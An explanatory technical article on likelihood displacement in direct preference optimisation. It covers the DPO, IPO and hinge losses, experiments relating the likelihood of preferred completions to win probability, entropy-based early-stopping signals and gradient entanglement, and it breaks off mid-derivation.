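# Likelihood displacement in direct preference optimisation: why a higher likelihood for preferred completions does not guarantee better win rates

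## Preference pairs, the DPO loss, and the difference between likelihood and win rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Several related methods do the same, and researchers call the family direct alignment algorithms. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists preference tuning as one of three methods that developers apply after pretraining, alongside instruction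 tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answers often falls even as the training loss improves, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Models that give the preferred answers a higher probability also do not reliably win more comparisons against other models. Raising that probability past the point where output quality stops improving is called likelihood over-optimisation. The findings about displacement and win rates are easy to confuse because both concern the probability of preferred answers and both differ from what one would expect of DPO.

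### Token probabilities and log-likelihood

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a vector from the text so far, called the hidden embedding. It takes the dot product of this vector with each vocabulary token's own vector, called its unembedding, to get one score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. This gives positive probabilities that sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

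The probability of a whole answer, or completion, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Because such products become tiny, researchers work with logarithms and add:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion, $y_{<k}$ its tokens before the $k$-th, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, also called the policy. The left-hand side is the log-likelihood, which is never above zero and is closer to zero for more probable completions. For example, a three-token completion whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-likelihood −2.30.

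A completion's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, and it falls with every token added, so long completions have low log-likelihoods even when each token is quite probable. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. The three-token completion, for example, averages −0.77 per token. A fall of 40 in the sum is a fall of 0.8 per token for a 50-token completion, but only 0.1 per token for a 400-token one. Some studies use the sum, some use the average, and some use both in the same experiment. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained with the sum for DPO and IPO and with the average for the hinge loss, and reported averages throughout.

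Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training. It trains the model on prompts with good completions, minimising the negative log-likelihood of those completions, which raises the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. As Lambert points out, SFT updates the model per token towards one specific answer. Preference training works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

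### Preference pairs, on-policy and off-policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred completion $y^+$ and a dispreferred completion $y^-$. Many papers call the two completions "chosen" and "rejected". The pair records only which completion the annotator liked better, so both may be good or both may be bad.

Preference data are on-policy if the completions come from the model about to be trained, and off-policy if they come from people or other models. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as essentially an on-policy procedure, in which one samples two completions from the reference model, collects a human label, and then trains. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred completions, so that DPO starts from a model at least close to the data. They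 did this for a dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of responses from an unknown model. Even on-policy data become less so during training, because the pairs stay fixed while each step moves the model further from the one that generated them.

### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ scores every completion. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

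$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each completion by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

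$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible completions, far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, takes the probability that annotators prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference of the two rewards enters, both rewards belong to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Choosing the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable then means minimising the DPO loss:

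$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

averaged over the dataset. $\Delta$ is the margin relative to the reference model: how much more the preferred completion has gained in log-likelihood than the dispreferred one.

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger model does not remove the error that results when real preferences break this pattern.

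Two other losses recur in the experiments. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has a different aim, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out: to maximise the probability of winning against a fixed policy, again with a KL penalty. Its loss on a pair is a squared distance from a target margin,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

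so a margin beyond the target costs as much as one that falls short. The hinge loss comes from sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted to human preferences in *SLiC-HF*. It uses the plain difference in log-likelihood, without a reference model, and stops at zero once that difference reaches $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

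### Equal losses at different likelihoods

All three formulas depend on the policy only through a difference between two log-likelihoods. Suppose both completions in a pair have a log-likelihood of −100 under the reference model, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$. One policy raises the log-likelihood of the preferred completion and lowers that of the dispreferred one. A second policy lowers both, but lowers that of the dispreferred completion by more.

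| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | DPO loss | IPO loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 | 100 | 1 |
| Policy that raises the preferred completion | −95 | −105 | 10 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that lowers both completions | −140 | −150 | 10 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |

One policy makes the preferred completion about 150 times as probable as before, while the other makes both completions less probable and cuts the preferred one's probability by a factor of more than $10^{17}$. Each loss has the same value for both policies. DPO also gives the pair the same weight in its next update, $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, down from 0.5 at the start, and this weight goes to zero as the margin grows. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination, because adding the same constant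 to both log-likelihoods leaves the loss unchanged. Once the margin is large enough, nothing in the loss raises the two log-likelihoods again.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes minimising the DPO loss as solving one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected completions. In its example, which softens the preference labels slightly so that the loss has a finite optimum, the preferred completion must end up 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper gives the second pair as 0.001 and 0.0002, but their ratio is only 5.) The two probabilities cannot sum to more than one, which limits how far they can rise, but they can keep the same ratio however small they become.

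The apparent conflict with the derivation, which was meant to give the exact solution of the RLHF problem, comes from how few completions the data cover. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the preference labels and a regularising part that does not. If the comparisons cover every possible completion, the regularising part reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference model, so it constrains the overall level of likelihood. A real dataset has only a few completions per prompt, often two, and on these the regularising part depends only on the gap within each pair.

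Because the DPO loss depends on the reference model, a policy can have the same loss even if it assigns a far higher probability to the dispreferred completion. If the reference log-likelihoods were −120 for the preferred completion and −100 for the dispreferred one, a policy at −115 and −105 would again have a margin of 10 and a DPO loss of 0.313.

### Likelihood displacement

That the loss permits a fall in the preferred likelihood does not mean that training produces one. Many researchers have nevertheless observed it, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon a formal definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that training reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

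$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x).$$

Likelihood displacement has occurred for a single pair if the log-likelihood of the preferred completion is lower at the end of training than at the start, even though the loss has fallen. The condition on the loss excludes failed runs in which the loss rises. The log-likelihood comparison does not include the dispreferred completion, whose log-likelihood typically falls even further.

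Because the definition averages log-likelihoods summed over tokens, a few large falls can outweigh many small gains. If the log-likelihoods of seven preferred completions rise by 5 each and that of an eighth falls by 40, the average falls and the dataset shows displacement. A reported average is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs displacement affects.

When both completions in a pair lose probability, other completions must gain it, but the definition of likelihood displacement does not specify which ones. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the completions that gain probability are as preferable as $y^+$, and catastrophic if they are substantially less so. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the preferred completion is "The capital is Canberra." If probability moves to "Canberra is the capital of Australia," the answer is still correct. If it moves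 to "The capital is Sydney," training has made the model worse. The log-likelihood of the preferred completion can fall by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at other completions, most directly the ones the model now generates. The fall itself comes from the effect that an update for one completion has on the other.

### Win rate and win probability

Developers train on preferences because they want better answers, and they usually measure success by comparison. A judge sees the model's answer beside a competitor's and picks one. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the win rate as an expectation over three draws:

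$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\,\big[\,p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\,\big]$$

The prompt comes from the set of interest, the answer $y$ from the model and the answer $y_0$ from the competitor $\pi_0$, and $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$. Win rate differs from the quantities in the earlier formulas because $y$ is sampled from the model, so each possible answer counts in proportion to how often the model gives it. Log-likelihood, margin and DPO loss all use completions from a dataset, however rarely the model would produce them.

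Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to a rescaling of the judge's preferences, win rate is the only measure that is consistent with both those preferences and how often answers occur. DPO does not optimise win rate directly, and they show that the DPO loss can improve without any improvement in win rate.

A low DPO loss gives a narrower guarantee, about accuracy on preference pairs. Wills and colleagues count a pair as accurate when the policy has raised the preferred completion's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference model. This accuracy falls short of the best attainable by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of at most about 14 percentage points. They add that high accuracy does not establish that generated responses are better, since both completions may have lost probability.

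Some experiments replace the judge's verdict by a graded score. Shi and colleagues had a reward model score both answers and computed the win probability

$$P_{\text{win}} = \sigma(r_v - r_c),$$

where $r_v$ is the reward of the trained model's answer and $r_c$ that of the competitor's. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. An average of such values can disagree with a count of wins. A model that leads by 0.1 on nine prompts and trails by 3 on the tenth wins 90% of the comparisons, yet its mean win probability is about 0.48.

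The reliability of both measures depends on the judge. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from a model trained by RLHF. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned conciseness. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore reflect the wording of the question.

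In the SLiC-HF experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a summarisation model directly on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from other models. The loss on these fixed pairs fell, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer. When they built the pairs from the model's own samples instead, training converged. They suspected that the off-policy summaries were too different from what their model would write. The off-policy run still gave good results when stopped at the right moment. A ranking model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best on-policy run and 45% for the SFT model.

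A large change in the log-likelihood of a dataset completion may not directly affect what the model generates. A completion with a log-likelihood of −100 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so the model will practically never generate it word for word, before or after training. A change in its likelihood matters for win rate only through similar text whose probability rises or falls with it. Win rate can therefore rise despite displacement if probability moves to answers that are as good or better. A model can also assign more probability to the dataset's preferred completions without writing better answers to new prompts. Shi and colleagues found that a higher likelihood of preferred completions did not consistently raise win probability and could accompany a lower one. If a method prevents displacement by keeping the preferred likelihood from falling, its effect on win rate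 still has to be measured separately.

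## Preferred likelihood against win probability in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters

Shi and colleagues measured preferred likelihood and win probability throughout training, on models of two sizes, to find out whether developers need to keep the likelihood of preferred completions high. The best answers often came from models with a middling preferred likelihood. Many developers try to keep this likelihood high. The teams behind Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss, which pushes up the likelihood of the preferred completion as SFT does.

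### Models, data and judge

One of the two models has 7 billion parameters and private weights. The other is Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. Both had gone through instruction tuning before the experiments.

The researchers used two sets of preference pairs. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers. The researchers used a version with 62,600 pairs for training and 647 for evaluation. The other set, BinarizedPref, is private and has more than 100,000 examples, covering conversations in several languages, synthetic code, and specialised tasks such as tool use, safety and writing to a given length.

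Shi and colleagues trained with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, and tried six values of one setting for each. For DPO the setting was $\beta$ and for IPO it was $\tau$. The hinge loss has no reference model, so they added a term that does use one, and varied its weight $\alpha$:

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(1 - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

This term is 1.31 if the preferred log-likelihood is unchanged, 0.69 if it has risen by 1, and 2.13 if it has fallen by 1. The loss in the hinge runs therefore penalised displacement directly, unlike plain DPO and IPO. Training lasted at most one pass through the data, which for UltraFeedback is about 1,950 steps with batches of 32.

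To measure quality, the researchers had each model answer 433 prompts, including coding, reasoning, question answering and length control. A reward model then compared the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, which is some evidence that it tracks human preferences. But the reward model and the prompts are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the evaluation or check whether the reward model favours a particular style. With 433 prompts, an average win probability has a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

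### The best checkpoints at middling likelihoods

The main analysis relates the average log-likelihood per token of the preferred completions in the evaluation set to win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo, with data points taken every 500 training steps. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line and a quadratic curve to these points. The quadratic had a lower root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance between a fit and the points, by 24.4% for the 7B model and 25.8% for the 35B model. Comparisons with the other four competitors gave similar results.

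A quadratic always fits the same points at least as well as a straight line, because a line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero, so the size of the improvement is more informative. Adding that one term made the errors 24 to 26% smaller, which means the sum of squared errors fell by 43 to 45%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the plot contains far fewer independent observations than points. But even with only 18 independent observations, one for each combination of method and setting, a standard test would put the probability of so large an improvement by chance below 1%. The relationship is therefore very probably curved, but it may not have a peak, since a quadratic also fits better than a line when data rise and then level off.

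The evidence for a peak comes mainly from heatmaps, which plot a checkpoint from every 50 steps by its preferred and dispreferred likelihood and colour it by win probability. The best checkpoints were often in the middle range. They did not always lie on the Pareto frontier of high preferred and low dispreferred likelihood, where no other checkpoint does better on one without doing worse on the other. They would have done so if separating the two completions were all that mattered. This evidence also has a weakness, because the highest of many noisy values is likely to fall where most of the checkpoints are, which may well be the middle.

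The likelihood gap between preferred and dispreferred completions was no better a guide to win probability than the preferred likelihood, and the runs with the widest gap did not have the highest win probability. In the DPO and IPO runs of the 7B model on UltraFeedback, very wide gaps coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data. The 35B model showed a similar pattern on the private dataset. Zhang and Ranganath describe one way this can happen, in which an update improves the ranking of two answers in the dataset but moves probability to bad answers outside it.

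The amount of training is a serious confounder here. In the DPO and IPO runs, the preferred likelihood fell as training went on, so many high-likelihood checkpoints had barely started to learn from the preference pairs. This helps explain why they won less often than checkpoints from the middle of training. Late in training, whatever damages the model may lower both its win probability and the likelihood of good text. Win probability plotted against preferred likelihood would then show a hump even if the likelihood had no effect on quality.

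Shi and colleagues also checked whether answer length could explain the pattern, as it might if the judge liked long answers. They found no significant correlation between preferred likelihood and the average length of the model's answers. The coefficient was −0.114 for the 7B model ($p = 0.27$) and 0.198 for the 35B model ($p = 0.17$). These values imply that the tests used about 97 and 49 points. The points include repeated checkpoints from the same runs, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-values imply. The test makes a simple length effect less likely, but a Pearson correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If answers were longest at middling likelihoods, which could produce the hump in win probability, the coefficient could still be close to zero.

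### Runs with an added NLL term

The NLL experiments come closer to a causal test because they deliberately change the preferred likelihood while keeping the data and number of steps fixed. Shi and colleagues trained the 7B model on UltraFeedback with DPO at three values of $\beta$. At each value, they tried four weights for an added NLL term, which trains the model to raise the likelihood of every token in the preferred completion.

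At some values of $\beta$, the weight of the NLL term made little difference to either the preferred likelihood or win probability. Where the term raised the likelihood, answers did not reliably improve, and a higher likelihood could accompany a lower win probability. The researchers repeated the sweep with IPO on the same data, and with DPO on the 35B model and the private dataset. In the 35B runs, models with similar likelihoods tended to have similar win probabilities and similarly diverse outputs throughout training.

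These results make it harder to dismiss the likelihood as a by-product of training time, but they do not fully isolate its effect, since a model that moves towards the dataset's wording may also change in style, length or knowledge. Developers can control the likelihood with the NLL term, but the best weight depends on where the likelihood would otherwise end up. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the weight during training instead of fixing it in advance.

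### Later experiments on likelihood and quality

In some later work, by contrast, a higher likelihood for preferred completions seems to accompany better win rates. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the dispreferred completion's term in the DPO loss by a factor below one, which weakens the push against that completion. They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback. The preferred completions ended up more likely than under ordinary DPO, but the models ranked slightly fewer test pairs correctly. The modified models could beat the DPO models on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and consistently won more direct comparisons with them.

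A higher likelihood went with better answers here, which contradicts any claim that lower is always better but is consistent with answer quality peaking at an intermediate likelihood. Ordinary DPO had greatly reduced the likelihood of the preferred completions on both training and test pairs, so its models may have been below the best range. A modest increase would then bring them closer to it. Yang and colleagues recommend a factor close to one because a smaller factor reduces the margin more.

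In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) took the view that some displacement helps and too much harms. They worked with SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages the log-likelihood over tokens and has no reference model, and added a parameter that makes displacement stronger or weaker. After tuning, their method improved on SimPO by a relative 7 to 10% or so on instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. This is consistent with a moderate amount of displacement being best, but the parameter changes the whole shape of the loss, so the gain may not come from the change in likelihood.

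Longer training also harms some methods more than others. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. A public reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of the untrained base model on 68% of prompts after three passes through the data, and on 66% after nine. For a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B trained further with SimPO, the corresponding win rate against the starting model fell from 63% to 34%. DPO at a common setting can thus run for much longer than one pass without a large drop in win rate, at least against a weak competitor.

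Several other studies found that quality first rises and then falls, but they measured the KL divergence from the reference model instead of the preferred likelihood. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this pattern as common among direct alignment algorithms. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), most existing methods declined in quality within two passes through the data when the penalty for leaving the reference model was weak ($\beta = 0.01$). The experiments used summarisation and dialogue data, with three random seeds. These results support the finding that too much preference training can reduce quality. They are weaker evidence about the preferred likelihood, because a model can move far from its reference while the likelihood of any given completion rises, falls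 or stays the same.

Shi and colleagues say their curves show "clear scaling law behaviour". A scaling law is usually a formula that predicts how a result changes with a quantity such as model size. Two models are too few to establish one, and since the 7B model is unnamed, it is unclear whether the two differ only in size. Even *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers three sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, presents its analysis as a first step. The 7B and 35B curves are better read as two observations of the same qualitative pattern.

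### Factual recall and diversity of output

Shi and colleagues propose that a somewhat lower preferred likelihood may help because of a trade-off between recall and diversity. In their account, a model with a very high likelihood has memorised particular patterns, which helps it reproduce facts. A model with a slightly lower likelihood can vary its wording more, and so performs better on prompts it has not seen.

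The recall tests used 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions with short reference answers. Models that gave the preferred completions a higher likelihood had higher word-level F1 scores. This score combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, so it strongly favours short answers. When asked how many Rings of Power there were, a high-likelihood model answered "20" and scored 100%. A model with a middling likelihood also gave 20, but in a full sentence that listed who received the rings, and scored 8.7%.

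Differences in style may therefore explain part of the difference in F1. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the 7B model's answers to NaturalQuestions were correct, whatever their wording. Scores were higher overall and showed a similar trend, so style is probably not the whole explanation. But better recall need not mean that training made the model memorise more, because the preferred completions in UltraFeedback are not the answers to these questions. Models with a high likelihood may have changed less during training and so kept more of the factual recall they had before it.

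*When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports a related result for models' own answers rather than the preferred completions in a dataset. The probability a model assigned to its answers correlated almost perfectly with their correctness on a set of mathematics problems, and positively but more weakly on tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and coding. The correlation was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. High probability thus seems to be a better sign of quality when a question has one right answer than when many answers would do.

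Diversity here is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words across all of a model's answers, corrected for length. Within each algorithm, runs with a lower preferred likelihood generally produced more distinct sequences. Diversity and win probability rose together early in training, but later diversity kept rising while win probability fell. Shi and colleagues conclude that some diversity is useful and too much is harmful. However, random words would also score very highly on this measure, so a simpler possible explanation is that the later answers contained more nonsense rather than more useful variety.

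Later measurements complicate the explanation further, because DPO usually made models less diverse. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a model's answers to the same prompt became less varied at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. This held for two sets of prompts, and established measures of variety in wording and in meaning showed the same decline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of training. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct lost 38% during SFT, and its diversity collapsed during DPO. DPO did increase diversity slightly on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

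Both sets of findings can be true. Shi and colleagues measured variety across answers to different prompts, which can be high even when a model gives nearly the same answer each time to any one prompt. They also compared different runs of the same algorithm, whereas the later studies compared models before and after DPO. Still, if DPO usually narrows the range of answers to a prompt, greater diversity is unlikely to be the main reason it improves win rates.

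### Entropy and probability mass as warning signs

If the preferred likelihood can fall too far as well as stay too high, developers need some sign of when to stop. Shi and colleagues propose two, both based on the ten tokens that the model considers most likely at each step. One is the entropy of these ten probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

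Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, if all ten are equally likely. The researchers give the maximum as 1, which would require logarithms to base 10. The base changes the scale of the curve but not where it turns. The other sign is the combined probability of the ten tokens.

An invented example with three tokens instead of ten shows what each measure detects. Suppose the next token in the preferred completion has a probability of 0.80 before training. For the entropy column, the three probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

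| Distribution | Preferred token | Second token | Third token | All other tokens | Entropy of the three | Mass on the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Moderate fall | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Another token takes over | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Probability spreads widely | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.58 | 0.65 |

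After a moderate fall, the preferred token is still the most likely, but the alternatives have substantial probability and entropy is higher. If training keeps lowering the preferred token's probability and another token becomes dominant, entropy drops again. The preferred token's likelihood falls throughout, so it is not enough to detect this change. In the last row, a third of the probability has moved to many other tokens. Entropy among the top three still seems normal, and the problem is visible only in their total probability.

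In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, and its peak often coincided with the peak in win probability. Shi and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that tokens people do not want have become more probable than those in the preferred completions. In the hinge runs on UltraFeedback, however, entropy kept rising while the probability mass on the top ten tokens shrank and the answers got worse. Such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

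How much it matters that the top ten tokens lose probability mass depends on how the model generates text. These experiments used a temperature of 0.5, which sharpened the distribution, and then sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 75% of the probability. As long as the top ten tokens held at least 75% after sharpening, no other token could be sampled. Developers who sample from the full distribution would notice the damage sooner.

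Entropy is the better supported of the two signs, since its link with win probability appeared at both model sizes and on both datasets. The loss of mass appeared only in the hinge runs on UltraFeedback. The researchers did not find it on the private dataset at either size, or in the runs that combined IPO with an NLL term.

Li and colleagues later found something close to the mass signal in 17 runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback. At each position in a set of dispreferred answers, they measured how much probability had moved during training and what share of it had gone to the base model's ten most likely tokens. Runs with a higher share tended to have higher win rates against the base model, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.87 according to two public reward models. Accuracy in ranking held-out pairs was negatively correlated with win rate. After three passes of DPO, the share was 77% and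 the win rate was 68%, compared with 4% and 7% for SimPO, whose answers had turned into strings of unrelated words.

The match is only partial, because Li and colleagues tracked the base model's top ten tokens, while Shi and colleagues tracked those of the model in training. This matters when a formerly rare token becomes dominant, since it is then in the trained model's top ten but not the base model's. In one of the 17 runs, a single token received 97% of the moved probability, and 99% of the answers were repetitive or almost empty. The probability mass on the trained model's own top ten would probably have looked normal in that run, and falling entropy would have been the better warning sign. All 17 runs also started from a base model without instruction tuning, unlike those of Shi and colleagues.

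### Early stopping

Shi and colleagues suggest that developers monitor both signals and stop training when entropy falls below a threshold. Alternatively, they suggest adding noise, or a loss term that keeps entropy and top-ten mass from falling too far. They warn against applying such a term too strictly, because some prompts, such as a request for a random number between 0 and 10, call for a broad distribution.

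The signals come from the same curves that revealed the decline in win probability, so a proper test would fix a threshold in advance, use it to stop new runs, and compare the resulting models with those from other stopping rules. Stopping at the first fall in entropy could also end training too early. When the 7B model trained on the private dataset, entropy fell and later rose again, and win probability improved as it rose.

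Research on other kinds of training gives mixed support for entropy as a warning sign. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) examines five SFT checkpoints, with three random seeds each, before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Checkpoints with lower entropy tended to perform worse later, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between entropy and performance. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained itself on mathematics over 15 rounds. Its accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then declined, while entropy and the number of distinct word sequences fluctuated without a clear signal.

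The preference margin is easier to compute than the two proposed signals but is a poor stopping rule. Li and colleagues measured the margin at which a single token began to receive most of the moved probability in two models of the same size, trained with a loss that ranks several answers at once. This happened at an average log-likelihood gap of 13 to 27 per token in OLMo-3-7B and 44 to 59 in OLMo-2-7B. A threshold low enough to prevent this in OLMo-3-7B would have stopped OLMo-2-7B's training long before the problem appeared.

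## How the loss can lower the likelihood of both completions

Sasaki and Sato (2026) give a clear example of likelihood displacement in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, an early language model with 355 million parameters, for 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues with human preference labels. They recorded the log-likelihood of both completions, summed over tokens and averaged over the pairs.

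| Passes through the data | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The average log-likelihood fell by 61 for the preferred completions and by 178 for the dispreferred ones. The reference log-likelihoods stay fixed, so the average margin in the DPO loss grew by the difference, about 117. These figures leave out the first pass. The preferred completions would have had to gain more than 61 in that pass to end up more likely than before training, which is improbable because their average moved by only about a third of a unit per pass over the next 99.

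The likelihoods of both completions can fall even in a short training run on a model with billions of parameters. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass over TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and measured likelihoods on held-out pairs. Under DPO, the log-likelihoods of both the preferred and dispreferred summaries tended to fall, with a larger drop for the dispreferred ones. The two also rose and fell together from step to step, which suggests that the same updates move both.

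### Gradient entanglement

The effect of a single DPO update on each completion explains why the curves move together. The gradient of a log-likelihood is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that parameter increases. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ and $g^-$ that of $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. The reference log-likelihoods are constants and drop out of the derivative, so the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

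$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance against this gradient. With step size $\eta$, the parameters change by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is a positive number. For a small step, the change in any quantity is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the step, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and it gives

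$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\right)$$

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

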